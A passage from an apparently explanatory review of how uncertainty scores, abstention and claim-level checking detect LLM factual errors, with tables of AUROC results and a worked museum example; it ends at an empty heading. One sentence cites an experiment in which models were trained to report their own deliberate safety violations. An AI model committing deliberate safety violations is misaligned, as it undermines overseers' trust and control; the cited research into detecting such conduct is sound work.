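Bouchard and colleagues compared most of these methods on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The models answered every prompt once for scoring and ten more times for comparison. A program split the scored answers into sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash split them into claims, about 22 to 32 per answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded each sentence and claim against the subject's Wikipedia article.

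The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. For methods with several variants, the range uses the best variant for each model.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims: agreement with sampled answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claims: graph-based | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claims: verbalised confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Claims: generated questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
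| Sentences: agreement with sampled answers | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Sentences: best match in each sampled answer | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentences: generated questions | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

Simple agreement was always within 0.01 of the best method. Graph-based scores often did slightly better, but this may be partly because they had five variants to choose from and agreement had three. They also needed about three times as many calls to a language model. Bouchard and colleagues therefore recommend agreement as the default, and found that five samples are usually enough.

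IUQ may have succeeded where Bouchard and colleagues got poor results because the two studies used generated questions differently. Bouchard and colleagues scored claims only by how consistent the short answers were with one another. IUQ compares the short answers with the original text and also keeps the agreement score, which already works without the questions.

Scoring claims worked better than scoring sentences, mainly because a sentence contained about five claims. If the museum answer had included the sentence "It opened in 1924 and holds 4,300 clocks," another answer would support the whole sentence only if it repeated both details. A single low score wouldn't show that the model's uncertainty was about the number and not the date. Generated questions were the exception and usually worked better on sentences, because a question like "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has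 a single complete answer.

The comparison between claims and sentences isn't entirely fair. Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims before testing but kept every sentence. The sentence grades were also less reliable. When GPT-4o regraded a sample, its grades matched Gemini's on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences. Both differences could have lowered the sentence scores.

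### Dropping doubtful claims

A developer can use these scores to remove the lowest-confidence claims from an answer, then have a language model rewrite the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-confidence half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 72% to about 90%. Accuracy also rose for the other models and on the other dataset, by varying amounts.

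Out of every 100 claims before editing, 72 were correct and 28 were not. The edited biographies kept 50, of which about 45 were correct, so the edit removed about 23 errors and 27 correct claims. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that the edited text sounds more confident because it leaves out doubtful claims instead of marking them, so readers may trust the remaining errors more.

In the museum answer, keeping only claims with a confidence above 0.5 raises the share of true claims from three of the six with settled verdicts to three of four. Raising the threshold to 0.91 leaves only the true claim about the harbour front (c1) and the false claim about the customs house (c4), so the share falls back to one half.

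Someone has to choose the threshold using claims whose truth is known, and that threshold may not suit other material. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set thresholds to catch a chosen share of a model's wrong answers to trivia questions, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. One method asked Llama 3 8B whether its answer was true. It missed the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the thresholds were chosen on other trivia questions, and by 25.5 points when they were chosen on mathematics problems. For semantic entropy, the error rose only from 3.5 to 7.3 points.

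### Short-answer methods on long text

Many uncertainty methods were designed for answers of a few words, and they often fail on longer ones. Two biographies of the same person look similar as wholes even when their details conflict, so comparing complete answers can hide the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured the correlation between uncertainty and the factual accuracy of biographies, where −1 would be perfect. For GPT-3.5, LUQ reached −0.71. Two methods designed for short answers did much worse. Counting groups of answers with different meanings reached −0.12, and measuring how far answers lie from the centre of the set reached −0.11. But a simple measure of shared wording reached −0.68, so comparing whole answers doesn't always fail.

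Bouchard and colleagues found that short-answer methods also varied widely between models and subjects. The researchers measured confidence, so a positive correlation with accuracy is good. A biography's average token probability correlated with its accuracy at 0.56 for GPT-4o mini but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, had correlations of 0.54 to 0.67 on biographies but −0.22 to 0.21 on science and geography.

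Bakman and colleagues tried three ways of applying uncertainty methods designed for short answers to single claims. The first and simplest treated the claim as the answer to the original prompt. The second generated a question that the claim would answer. The third also had the model answer that question, and measured uncertainty about the new answer if it matched the claim. If it didn't match, the claim got the highest possible uncertainty. The third approach generally worked best and the first worst, and averaging over five questions usually helped. The methods still worked less well than they did on short questions.

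### Token probabilities flag too many errors

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether token probabilities can locate the wrong words in a text. The researchers divided 157 biographies by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as names, dates and phrases, of which 15% were wrong. They scored each unit with token probabilities from other models. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, using the threshold that gave each method the best balance between precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged units that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong units that the method flagged.

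| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR, which weights tokens by their importance to the sentence | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus, which scores keywords and carries uncertainty forward | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

With plain token probabilities, 82 of every 100 flagged units were correct. Claim-conditioned probability found every error, but it flagged nearly every unit, so its precision was 15%, the same as the share of units that were wrong. Names and other informative words are often hard to predict even when they are right. Focus did better by using context, but most of the units it flagged were still correct.

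Errors were especially hard to find where they were rare. In the published version of the study, *HalluEntity* (2025), Yeh and colleagues grouped the biographies by the share of their units that were wrong. Where that share was below 10%, every method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only about 0.2.

ChatGPT wrote these biographies, but the probabilities came from other models, so the test measured how improbable the text was under Llama instead of how uncertain ChatGPT was. Fan and colleagues used each model's probabilities for its own text. Across five open models, three token-based scores averaged AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies, compared with 0.85 for agreement across samples. On broader topics, they averaged 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.73. Using the wrong model therefore doesn't fully explain why token probabilities performed poorly.

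*Enoki* (2026) reports improving on the HalluEntity results with a detector that extracts facts from the text and checks each one. Its AUROC was 0.80, only slightly above the 0.78 for Focus, but its average precision across thresholds was 0.55, compared with 0.40 for Focus. Higher average precision means fewer false alarms among the units the detector flags, which matters when errors are rare.

### Predicting an error and establishing one

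A high uncertainty score is a reason to suspect a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. The studies above could measure how well uncertainty predicts errors only because they checked the claims against Wikipedia or other sources. A developer therefore needs evidence-based scoring to show that an uncertainty score works, even if they later use the score without evidence.

Average uncertainty can nevertheless come close to the error rate. Zhang and colleagues compared LUQ with FActScore on biographies by six models, counting claims that Wikipedia didn't support as errors. GPT-4 had an average uncertainty of 20.8% and an error rate of 19.2%. For Vicuna, a much weaker model, the figures were 55.3% and 57.5%. The largest gap for any model was 6 percentage points.

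This match depends on the models and settings, because a developer can change the uncertainty score without changing what the model knows. If the developer turns off random sampling, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and its measured uncertainty falls to almost zero. The prompt can also affect the score. Bakman and colleagues found that telling a model to answer with confidence made probability-based methods worse at identifying its errors, though agreement-based methods were less affected.

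For c1 to c6 in the museum answer, uncertainty is one minus the confidence *p*, and the average is

(0.05 + 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.08 + 0.60 + 0.70)/6 = 0.32,

while the true error rate is 3/6 = 0.50. Most of the gap comes from the customs house, which is false but adds only 0.08 to the total. More samples would estimate that 0.08 more precisely without bringing it any closer to 1. Asking a separate question about the building's history wouldn't help either if the model firmly believes the wrong answer.

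The scores still help people decide what to check first. Someone with time to check only three of the six claims would pick the number of clocks, the repairs and the founder, and would find two of the three errors.

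## Whether uncertain statements can be told from wrong ones

All four views depend on how often a model is confident in a false claim, as with the customs house (c4). If a model's uncertainty separated true claims from false ones perfectly, the model could leave out every error and keep everything else. Penalising errors would then be enough, hedging would have little purpose, and uncertainty scores could replace checking against evidence. If uncertainty separates them poorly, penalising errors makes models withhold many correct answers, models hedge true and false claims alike, and only outside evidence can establish an error rate.

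Kim and colleagues studied whether hallucination detectors catch confident errors or mostly flag answers the model already has low confidence in. Yona and colleagues asked how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and how much correct information a model must leave out to avoid errors.

### How hallucination papers treat uncertainty

In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 35% of papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicted itself.

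Papers that define hallucinations as confident errors often do not apply this stricter definition in their methods. Of the 32 such papers the audit lists, only 15 distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, even partially. Seven use uncertainty as a proxy for hallucination, and ten treat all incorrect outputs alike.

One of the seven is SelfCheckGPT, which checks for disagreement among sampled answers. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a model can state a claim without hedging and still change it in the next sample, as it does with the number of clocks (c6). The audit and the survey both use "uncertainty" for the doubt a response expresses and for the doubt a method estimates, so the 23 authors who wanted to keep hallucination and uncertainty separate may not all have had the same distinction in mind.

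### Asking the question again

Kim and colleagues sort wrong answers by asking the same question in other ways. They use up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, several instructions about how to answer, and five settings for how randomly the model picks its words. If the original answer was wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one variant produces the right answer.
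- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variant produces the right answer, but at least one response expresses doubt.
- **Confabulation:** every response is wrong and none expresses doubt.

Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, but expressed uncertainty doesn't. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. In one example of such an illusion, many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's.

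The labels depend heavily on the instructions. One labelling scheme used three instructions that asked only for an answer. The other added a fourth, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. These are the shares of wrong answers with each label, using ten variants:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
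| The same three, plus one allowing "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Most errors are semantic illusions under both schemes, which suggests that the models often have the right answer but fail to give it. However, for a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Kim and colleagues treat a single right answer as evidence that the model can access the fact. They checked that the paraphrases didn't give the answer away, but the model could still have guessed correctly. Lucky guesses are more likely when a question has few plausible answers, such as the yes-or-no question of whether the museum closed in the 1950s.

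The labels are otherwise fairly stable. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed with those based on all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8.

### A flat error can count as expressed uncertainty

Suppose the evaluator asks how large the museum's collection is. The original answer, "4,300 clocks", is wrong. No variant gives the right number, but one gives "I don't know". The rule therefore labels the question "expressed uncertainty" and no longer counts the error as a hallucination, even though the answer the visitor saw expressed no uncertainty.

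The table suggests that this is the usual case under the second scheme. Adding the fourth instruction raised the share of expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. An extra instruction can't turn a semantic illusion into anything else, so at least 30 of those 32 percentage points must come from confabulations. By definition, the original answer to each of those questions was wrong and expressed no doubt. If the two schemes otherwise used the same responses, such answers made up over nine-tenths of the "expressed uncertainty" group.

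The rule can also make the opposite mistake. If a model first says "I don't know" and one paraphrase then produces the right answer, the rule assigns the label "semantic illusion", which counts as a hallucination. The treatment of hedges is also unclear. Kim and colleagues say in a footnote that expressed uncertainty includes answers such as "I am not sure but maybe ...", but their formal definition counts only a refusal or a stated confidence of zero. Under that definition, the hedged guess about repairs (c5) would count as a confident error.

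An evaluator could avoid these problems by first classifying the original answer from its wording, and then using the variants only to find out why it was wrong. Telling a semantic illusion from a confabulation would still be useful, because it indicates whether the model needs a better prompt or a missing fact.

The labels are also hard to apply to long answers because each label requires a short question with a known answer. For the museum response, someone would have to turn each claim into a question and look up the answer. That would be impossible for the claim about the workbench (c7), for which the checker found no evidence, and the claim about the museum's charm (c8), which has no right answer.

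### What the detectors flag

Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, running them on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They gave the methods only the original questions, not the variants or the labels. The table shows average results for seven methods that rely on uncertainty. A higher score means a higher estimated likelihood of hallucination, and the miss rate is the share of wrong answers that a method failed to flag.

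| Label | Score, answer only | Missed, answer only | Score, "I don't know" allowed | Missed, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.54 | 34.2% | 0.42 | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 0.43 | 35.6% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 22.9% | 0.57 | 30.8% |

Expressed uncertainty gets the highest score under both schemes. Kim and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty and warn that a detector could appear effective merely by finding answers that already express doubt.

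The labelling rule undermines the conclusion that detectors needlessly flag hedged answers. Under the first scheme, expressed uncertainty makes up only 2% of the errors. Under the second, most of the uncertainty group were errors that the model stated without hedging but no longer gave when another prompt allowed it to say "I don't know". An uncertainty detector should flag these errors, since the reader got no warning about them.

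The results show that detectors struggle with errors that a model repeats under every prompt. The detectors missed about half of the confabulations that remained when the model could answer "I don't know". However, these confabulations made up only 4% of the errors, and miss rates varied greatly between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. The miss rates also cover only wrong answers, so a detector that flagged every answer would get a perfect score.

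Methods based on the model's stated uncertainty were the worst at detecting confabulations, and those based on its internal activations were the best. Each group contained only two to four methods, so this result is tentative but worth further research.

Correcting confabulations was harder than detecting them. Under the first scheme, the uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

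### What it costs to avoid errors

Yona and colleagues argue that models don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to avoid errors without also losing many right answers. Most of the published AUROC values they reviewed for factual questions fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) reported an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Savage and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 reached 0.79 at best on medical questions. Kang and colleagues (2025) reported 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

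Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, to estimate how many correct answers a model must discard to reduce its errors. They drew each answer's confidence from one of two distributions, depending on whether the answer was right or wrong, and chose the distributions to resemble published results. The simulated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the errors from 25% to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. That share was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

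The 5% target is a share of all the questions, including those the model no longer answers. For every 100 questions, the model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. After the cut, it gives about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 12% of the answers users see are still wrong.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, avoid this ambiguity by reporting coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). The simulated model ends up with a coverage of 41% and a risk of 12%. To reduce the risk itself to 5%, the model would have to discard far more of its correct answers, about 97% with the distributions that Yona and colleagues used, because some wrong answers have very high confidence.

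AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones. Consider two invented models, each with 75 right answers, 25 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.71. Model A has lower confidence in 42% of its wrong answers than in all its other answers, while Model B has higher confidence in 42% of its right answers than in all its others. For both models, confidence in the remaining answers is uninformative.

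| Errors allowed per 100 questions | Correct answers lost by A | Correct answers lost by B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 46% |
| 0 | 100% | 58% |

A user can safely trust some of model B's answers, while model A only has some that a user should clearly reject. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the number of correct answers against the number of errors at every threshold.

The museum answer, with its AUROC of 0.78, resembles model A. A threshold of 0.5 removes two errors without removing any true claims. Removing the last error, the customs house, requires a threshold of at least 0.92, which also removes two of the three true claims, the opening date and the founder, and leaves only the harbour front (c1).

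### Measurements from 2026

Most of the figures Yona and colleagues cite come from older models, but newer measurements on factual questions are similar. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), two measures of how much sampled answers vary had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.79 on SimpleQA for three GPT-4.1 models and Llama 4 Maverick. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the same measures were close to chance for Maverick, at 0.54 and 0.48.

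Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, and had each model state its confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 0.65 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.77. The average across models was 0.70 on factual recall questions.

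*EarthRecord* (2026) tests even newer models as AI agents answering questions about satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both had an AUROC of 0.79, and GPT-6 Sol had one of 0.76. These questions don't test memory for facts, so the results show only that a much more capable model can still have an AUROC in the same range as older models.

Models with similar AUROCs can also differ greatly in how often they report high confidence. GPT-6.1 Sol reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 54.6% of its runs and was right in 97.6% of those. Opus 5.5 was right every time it reported such confidence, but it did so in only 1.9% of its runs. A user who accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would keep more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and almost none of Opus 5.5's.

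Some results are clearly better than the range that Yona and colleagues describe. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), two models built for making decisions had AUROCs of about 0.90. One of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gave a probability of at least 0.90 to 979 of its 1,271 answers (77% coverage), and only 2.7% of those were wrong. This is far better than the simulation, but the model made few errors to begin with, and it chose from a list of options, which is easier than recalling an obscure date.

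Semantic entropy can also score well with small models on some questions. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), it had an AUROC of 0.89 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA, but only 0.69 for a Llama model of the same size. With only 200 questions per model, the margins of error were wide.

Part of the gap comes from the measuring methods. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reports that a better way of deciding which sampled answers mean the same thing raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73 over 18 combinations of models and datasets. The models' answers hadn't changed, so the lower figure understated how much information the answers contained. The best method in the same comparison averaged 0.76, still well below the 0.95 that would allow strict filtering without discarding many correct answers.

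Mistakes by the checker also lower the AUROC, because a good confidence score looks wrong when the verdict is wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) shows this in a simulation. The study uses long-form tasks whose correct output is fixed in advance, which should remove most of these mistakes. Confidence in right and wrong details still overlapped substantially, so checker errors don't explain the whole shortfall in AUROC.

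### Better answers or better doubt?

Yona and colleagues also claim that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at detecting which facts they lack. Cacioli tested a version of this claim by taking the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 and checking how its successor responded to them.

| Older and newer model | Confident errors by the older model | Share the newer model answered correctly | Change in confidence on the rest |
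|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 points |

The Gemma pair fits the claim. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77, mainly because the newer model answered most of the questions correctly. Confidence in the remaining errors barely fell. Opus 4.5 became less confident about the errors it still made, so awareness of errors can improve too. But its successors had about the same AUROC, 0.81 and 0.79, even as their accuracy kept rising.

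Zhang, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models that developers train to abstain. They studied TruthRL, a training method that rewards a correct answer with 1 point, an abstention with 0 and an error with −1. They compared it with a program that withholds the original model's least confident answers until both have the same coverage. The difference in risk can then come only from giving better answers or from choosing better which ones to withhold. Their formula separates the two:

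risk = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*

Here *r*₀ is the original model's error rate, *c* is the coverage, and *D* is the share of withheld questions that the original model answered wrongly. *A* is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, *r*₀ is 0.25, *c* is 0.41 and *A* is 0. The model withholds 59 of every 100 answers, and 20 of those 59 are wrong, so *D* is 0.34 and the formula gives the same risk of 12%.

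Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, *D* was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the program using semantic entropy. With a simple token-probability score, it was only 59.5%. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing what to withhold than a good confidence score applied to the untrained model. Its remaining advantage came from better answers. These values of *D* can't be compared with the much lower ones in the simulation, because *D* also depends on how many of the original answers were wrong.

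### Errors that models hold with confidence

Uncertainty can't fully separate false claims from true ones if a model assigns some false claims as much certainty as true ones. *HACK* (2025) looked for errors on questions that the model had shown it could answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured.

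Such errors appeared in earlier models as well. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) studied text-davinci-003, a 2022 GPT-3 model. They asked it roughly 2,000 questions, then asked them again with the start of the answer already written, using phrases such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". The model repeated 83% to 90% of its right answers and 33% to 48% of its wrong ones. As a yes-or-no signal, repetition would have an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.75. It is a useful sign of a correct answer, but it misses a third to a half of the errors.

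Models are also overconfident when they judge other text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts on whether a text contained a hallucination, and that those verdicts included 69% of its errors. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, they would have included about 88% of its errors, so its high-confidence verdicts were only slightly more likely to be correct than its verdicts overall.

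### Would better probes close the gap?

Some researchers think that models encode more information about the truth than their answers reveal, and that better tools could extract this information. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell true text from false text by the activations the text produces inside the model. Outside users can't apply probes to most commercial models because they don't have access to the activations.

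The highest scores come from *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026). Its probes reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. No sampling-based method scored above 0.55 for any model on any dataset.

The poor results for sampling call for caution because similar methods reach 0.7 to 0.8 in other studies. This may be because the benchmark, rather than the tested models, supplied the answers. Sampling would then measure uncertainty about text other than the answers being scored, while a probe could succeed by recognising how fabricated answers are written. The study also reports each probe's results at the layer where it performed best, which somewhat inflates the probes' scores.

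*Grounding Probes* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison. Four models read a source and a text based on it, and a probe on their activations identified unsupported content with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. When the same models gave their verdicts in words, the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, so the activations evidently contained information that was not reflected in the verdicts. But the models could read the source, so the result doesn't show that a model can recognise a false claim about a museum from memory.

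The most relevant evidence comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who used factual questions and the models' own answers. They trained models only to answer accurately, then used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, the average risk was a modest 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other abstention methods. Training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but a new probe fitted after training separated right and wrong answers nearly as well as before. This supports the idea that activations can keep information that the output loses.

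Yona and colleagues reply that probes often generalise poorly to new kinds of questions. They also cite an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in which models learned to report their own deliberate safety violations but not their hallucinations. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. They welcome further work on probes but doubt that a single internal representation of truth covers every obscure fact.

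A convincing test would train a probe on some subjects and apply it to others, using obscure facts and the model's own answers. It would also report separate results for errors the model repeats almost every time, since sampling already catches many of the less consistent ones.

For the museum answer, a probe might well detect that the model is guessing the number of clocks, but resampling shows that too. The false claim about the customs house is harder to detect. If the model learned the building's real history but fails to produce it, a probe might find some trace of the right answer. If the training text contained only the false story about the building, the model has no information that contradicts it, and someone would have to check the town's records to find the error.

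## What to do with opinions and claims with no settled answer

No record could show whether the Ostermere museum is the most charming small museum on the coast (c8), because that is an opinion. The town's records could show whether it was once a customs house. The claim about Lowen's workbench (c7) is also either true or false, but the checker found no evidence. Other statements, such as a remark that a difference is "relatively small", are partly fact and partly opinion.

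An evaluator can drop opinions before scoring, count them as undecidable, check only the facts they contain, or report them separately. The table shows the museum answer's share of supported claims under each choice if c7 counts as unsupported.

| Treatment of c8 | Supported claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Count it as undecidable, with no credit | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Check only whether this is a small museum on the coast, and find that it is | 4 of 8 | 50% |
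| Report it separately | 3 of 7, plus one opinion | 43% |

### Reasons for and against each option

Opinions can be dropped from a factual accuracy score, as Song and colleagues do in VeriScore, because no evidence could make them right or wrong. But in some kinds of text, dropping everything unverifiable leaves little to score. Their extractor found about two verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies but only 0.03 in its short stories, or roughly one claim in a story of average length. Dropping an opinion also discards any facts inside it. If the Ostermere museum were fifty miles inland, c8 would contain an error that would not count toward the score.

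Opinions are often counted as undecidable by default, when they get past the filter and the checker finds nothing to confirm them. A scorer might also do this deliberately because a reader can't rely on an opinion as an established fact. However, FactBench's half penalty for undecidable claims makes sense as a rough estimate of how often they turn out to be false. An opinion can't turn out to be false, so the penalty measures nothing when applied to one. It also lowers the score of a model that gives an opinion because the user asked for it.

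The third option follows a definition in *AFaCTA* (2024), which describes a way to use language models to help label factual claims. *AFaCTA* defines an opinion as a judgment based on facts, and also counts it as a factual claim if it explicitly presents facts that someone could verify. This option catches errors that dropping opinions would miss, but the factual part may be trivial. The checkable part of c8 raises the score from 43% to 50%, even though it mostly repeats the museum's location, which c1 already gives.

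A judgment can also mislead, even if the facts behind it are correct. In FactBench's example about graphics cards, a response gives memory bandwidths of 448 and 360 GB/s and calls the difference relatively small. Both figures could pass a check, but the first is 24% higher than the second, and a buyer might not consider that small.

Reporting opinions separately avoids most of these problems. The evaluator would report that the evidence supported three of the seven factual claims and the answer also contained one opinion. The reader can then see how much of the response the score leaves out. But a leaderboard usually needs a single number. Separate reporting also depends on sorting opinions from facts correctly, as does every other option except counting all unsupported statements alike.

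### How pipelines decide what is verifiable

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), a collection of ChatGPT answers for testing automatic fact-checkers, sorts statements into four categories: factual claims, opinions, statements that aren't claims (such as questions and commands), and others, such as "As a language model, I cannot...". Only factual claims worth checking go on to the search for evidence. The corrected response keeps the opinions in their original places.

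FactBench's extractor labels objective statements "Fact" and potentially subjective ones "Claim", but sends both to the checker, so the labels don't directly affect the score. An evaluator could still use them to report the two groups separately.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reprints a stricter test, which it credits to FactBench. A language model reads each claim in isolation and decides, without looking for evidence, whether anyone could verify it. The claim must be specific, with no unclear references such as "the war". It must be objective, so a claim that uses words like "attractive" or "significant" fails unless it defines them in measurable terms. It must also assert something about the past or present, although a hypothetical statement passes if it includes its own condition ("if X happened, Y would").

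The worked examples in the two prompts show how fine these distinctions are:

| Statement, paraphrased | Test | Label |
|---|---|---|
| One graphics card has a slight edge in memory bandwidth | Fact or Claim | Fact |
| The difference in bandwidth is relatively small | Fact or Claim | Claim |
| A company is a leading chemical company | Fact or Claim | Fact |
| The company is a reputable pharmaceutical company | Fact or Claim | Claim |
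| Gold could be more viable in consumer electronics if its price fell | Verifiable or not | Verifiable |
| Obese people without metabolic problems can be healthy | Verifiable or not | Not verifiable |

"A slight edge" and "relatively small" describe the same gap between the same cards but get different labels. "More viable" passes the verifiability test because it implies a measurable economic tendency, while "healthy" fails because the claim doesn't define it. But doctors have many measures of health, and "viable" is hardly more precise. The claim about the museum's charm clearly fails, though the bandwidth sentence could pass or fail because "relatively small" is a judgment about a physical quantity.

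These decisions can also affect what models write. Liu and Wang use the test in training, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. In the final stage, each correct claim adds 0.4 points and each incorrect one subtracts 0.6, but if the claims score too low for verifiability, the whole output gets −1. This penalty discourages vague claims that can't be wrong. It could also discourage a model from answering opinion questions, such as whether the museum is worth a detour.

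A factual statement can have no settled answer because its meaning is unclear. Claimify, the method presented in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), extracts a claim only when there is high confidence in the correct interpretation of the text. This avoids checking a misreading of the response, but an evaluator should count the skipped sentences, since a vague response could otherwise look more accurate than a clear one.

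### How reliable the sorting is

People often disagree about what is verifiable. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues asked two annotators to judge whether each of the 4,467 units in their human study was "independent", meaning verifiable and understandable on its own. Both said yes for 82.6% of the units, and Cohen's kappa was 0.53, slightly below the 0.57 for whether a unit was factual.

The two figures for independence imply that the annotators disagreed on about 10% of the units and both rejected only about 7%. So they disagreed on more than half of the units that at least one of them rejected. The units had already passed FactBench's filter, which probably removed the easiest cases. The label also mixes opinions with unclear pronouns, so the study doesn't show how well people agree on opinions alone.

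Factcheck-Bench contains too few opinions to provide much evidence about difficult cases. Of 678 statements, annotators labelled 661 as factual claims worth checking, 16 as opinions and one as not a claim. Wang and colleagues chose responses that were full of facts and likely to contain errors, so the 2.4% share of opinions doesn't represent ordinary conversations.

A classifier that sorts verifiable from unverifiable claims can seem better than it is if it does well only on the verifiable ones. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024) collected 1,448 medical claims from Twitter and had annotators look for evidence in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They trained a classifier to predict from a claim's text whether annotators would find evidence. Its F1 score was 0.82 for verifiable claims and 0.27 for unverifiable ones.

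Annotators found evidence for 69% of the claims. On a test set with the same mix, a program that called every claim verifiable would match the classifier's score of 0.82. The classifier also did no better than chance at finding unverifiable claims, since picking 31% of the claims at random would score about 0.31 on that group.

In this study, "unverifiable" means that an annotator had refined the search for three minutes without finding evidence, so it also doesn't mean subjective. For about 20% of these claims, the annotators were confident evidence existed, and for another quarter or so they were confident it didn't. The study therefore shows how hard it is to predict a failed search, as with the workbench, but provides little evidence about recognising an opinion like c8.

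*DEER* (2025), a more recent benchmark for expert reports by AI research agents, had a better result. GPT-5-mini separated claims that need outside evidence from those that don't with an F1 of 79 out of 100. The claims that don't need outside evidence were about the report's structure, internal to the report or impossible to support, so opinions were at most part of that group. An F1 of 79 is good enough to remove much of the material that a checker shouldn't see, but probably not to compare two models whose scores differ by a point or two.

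### When adjectives lower a model's score

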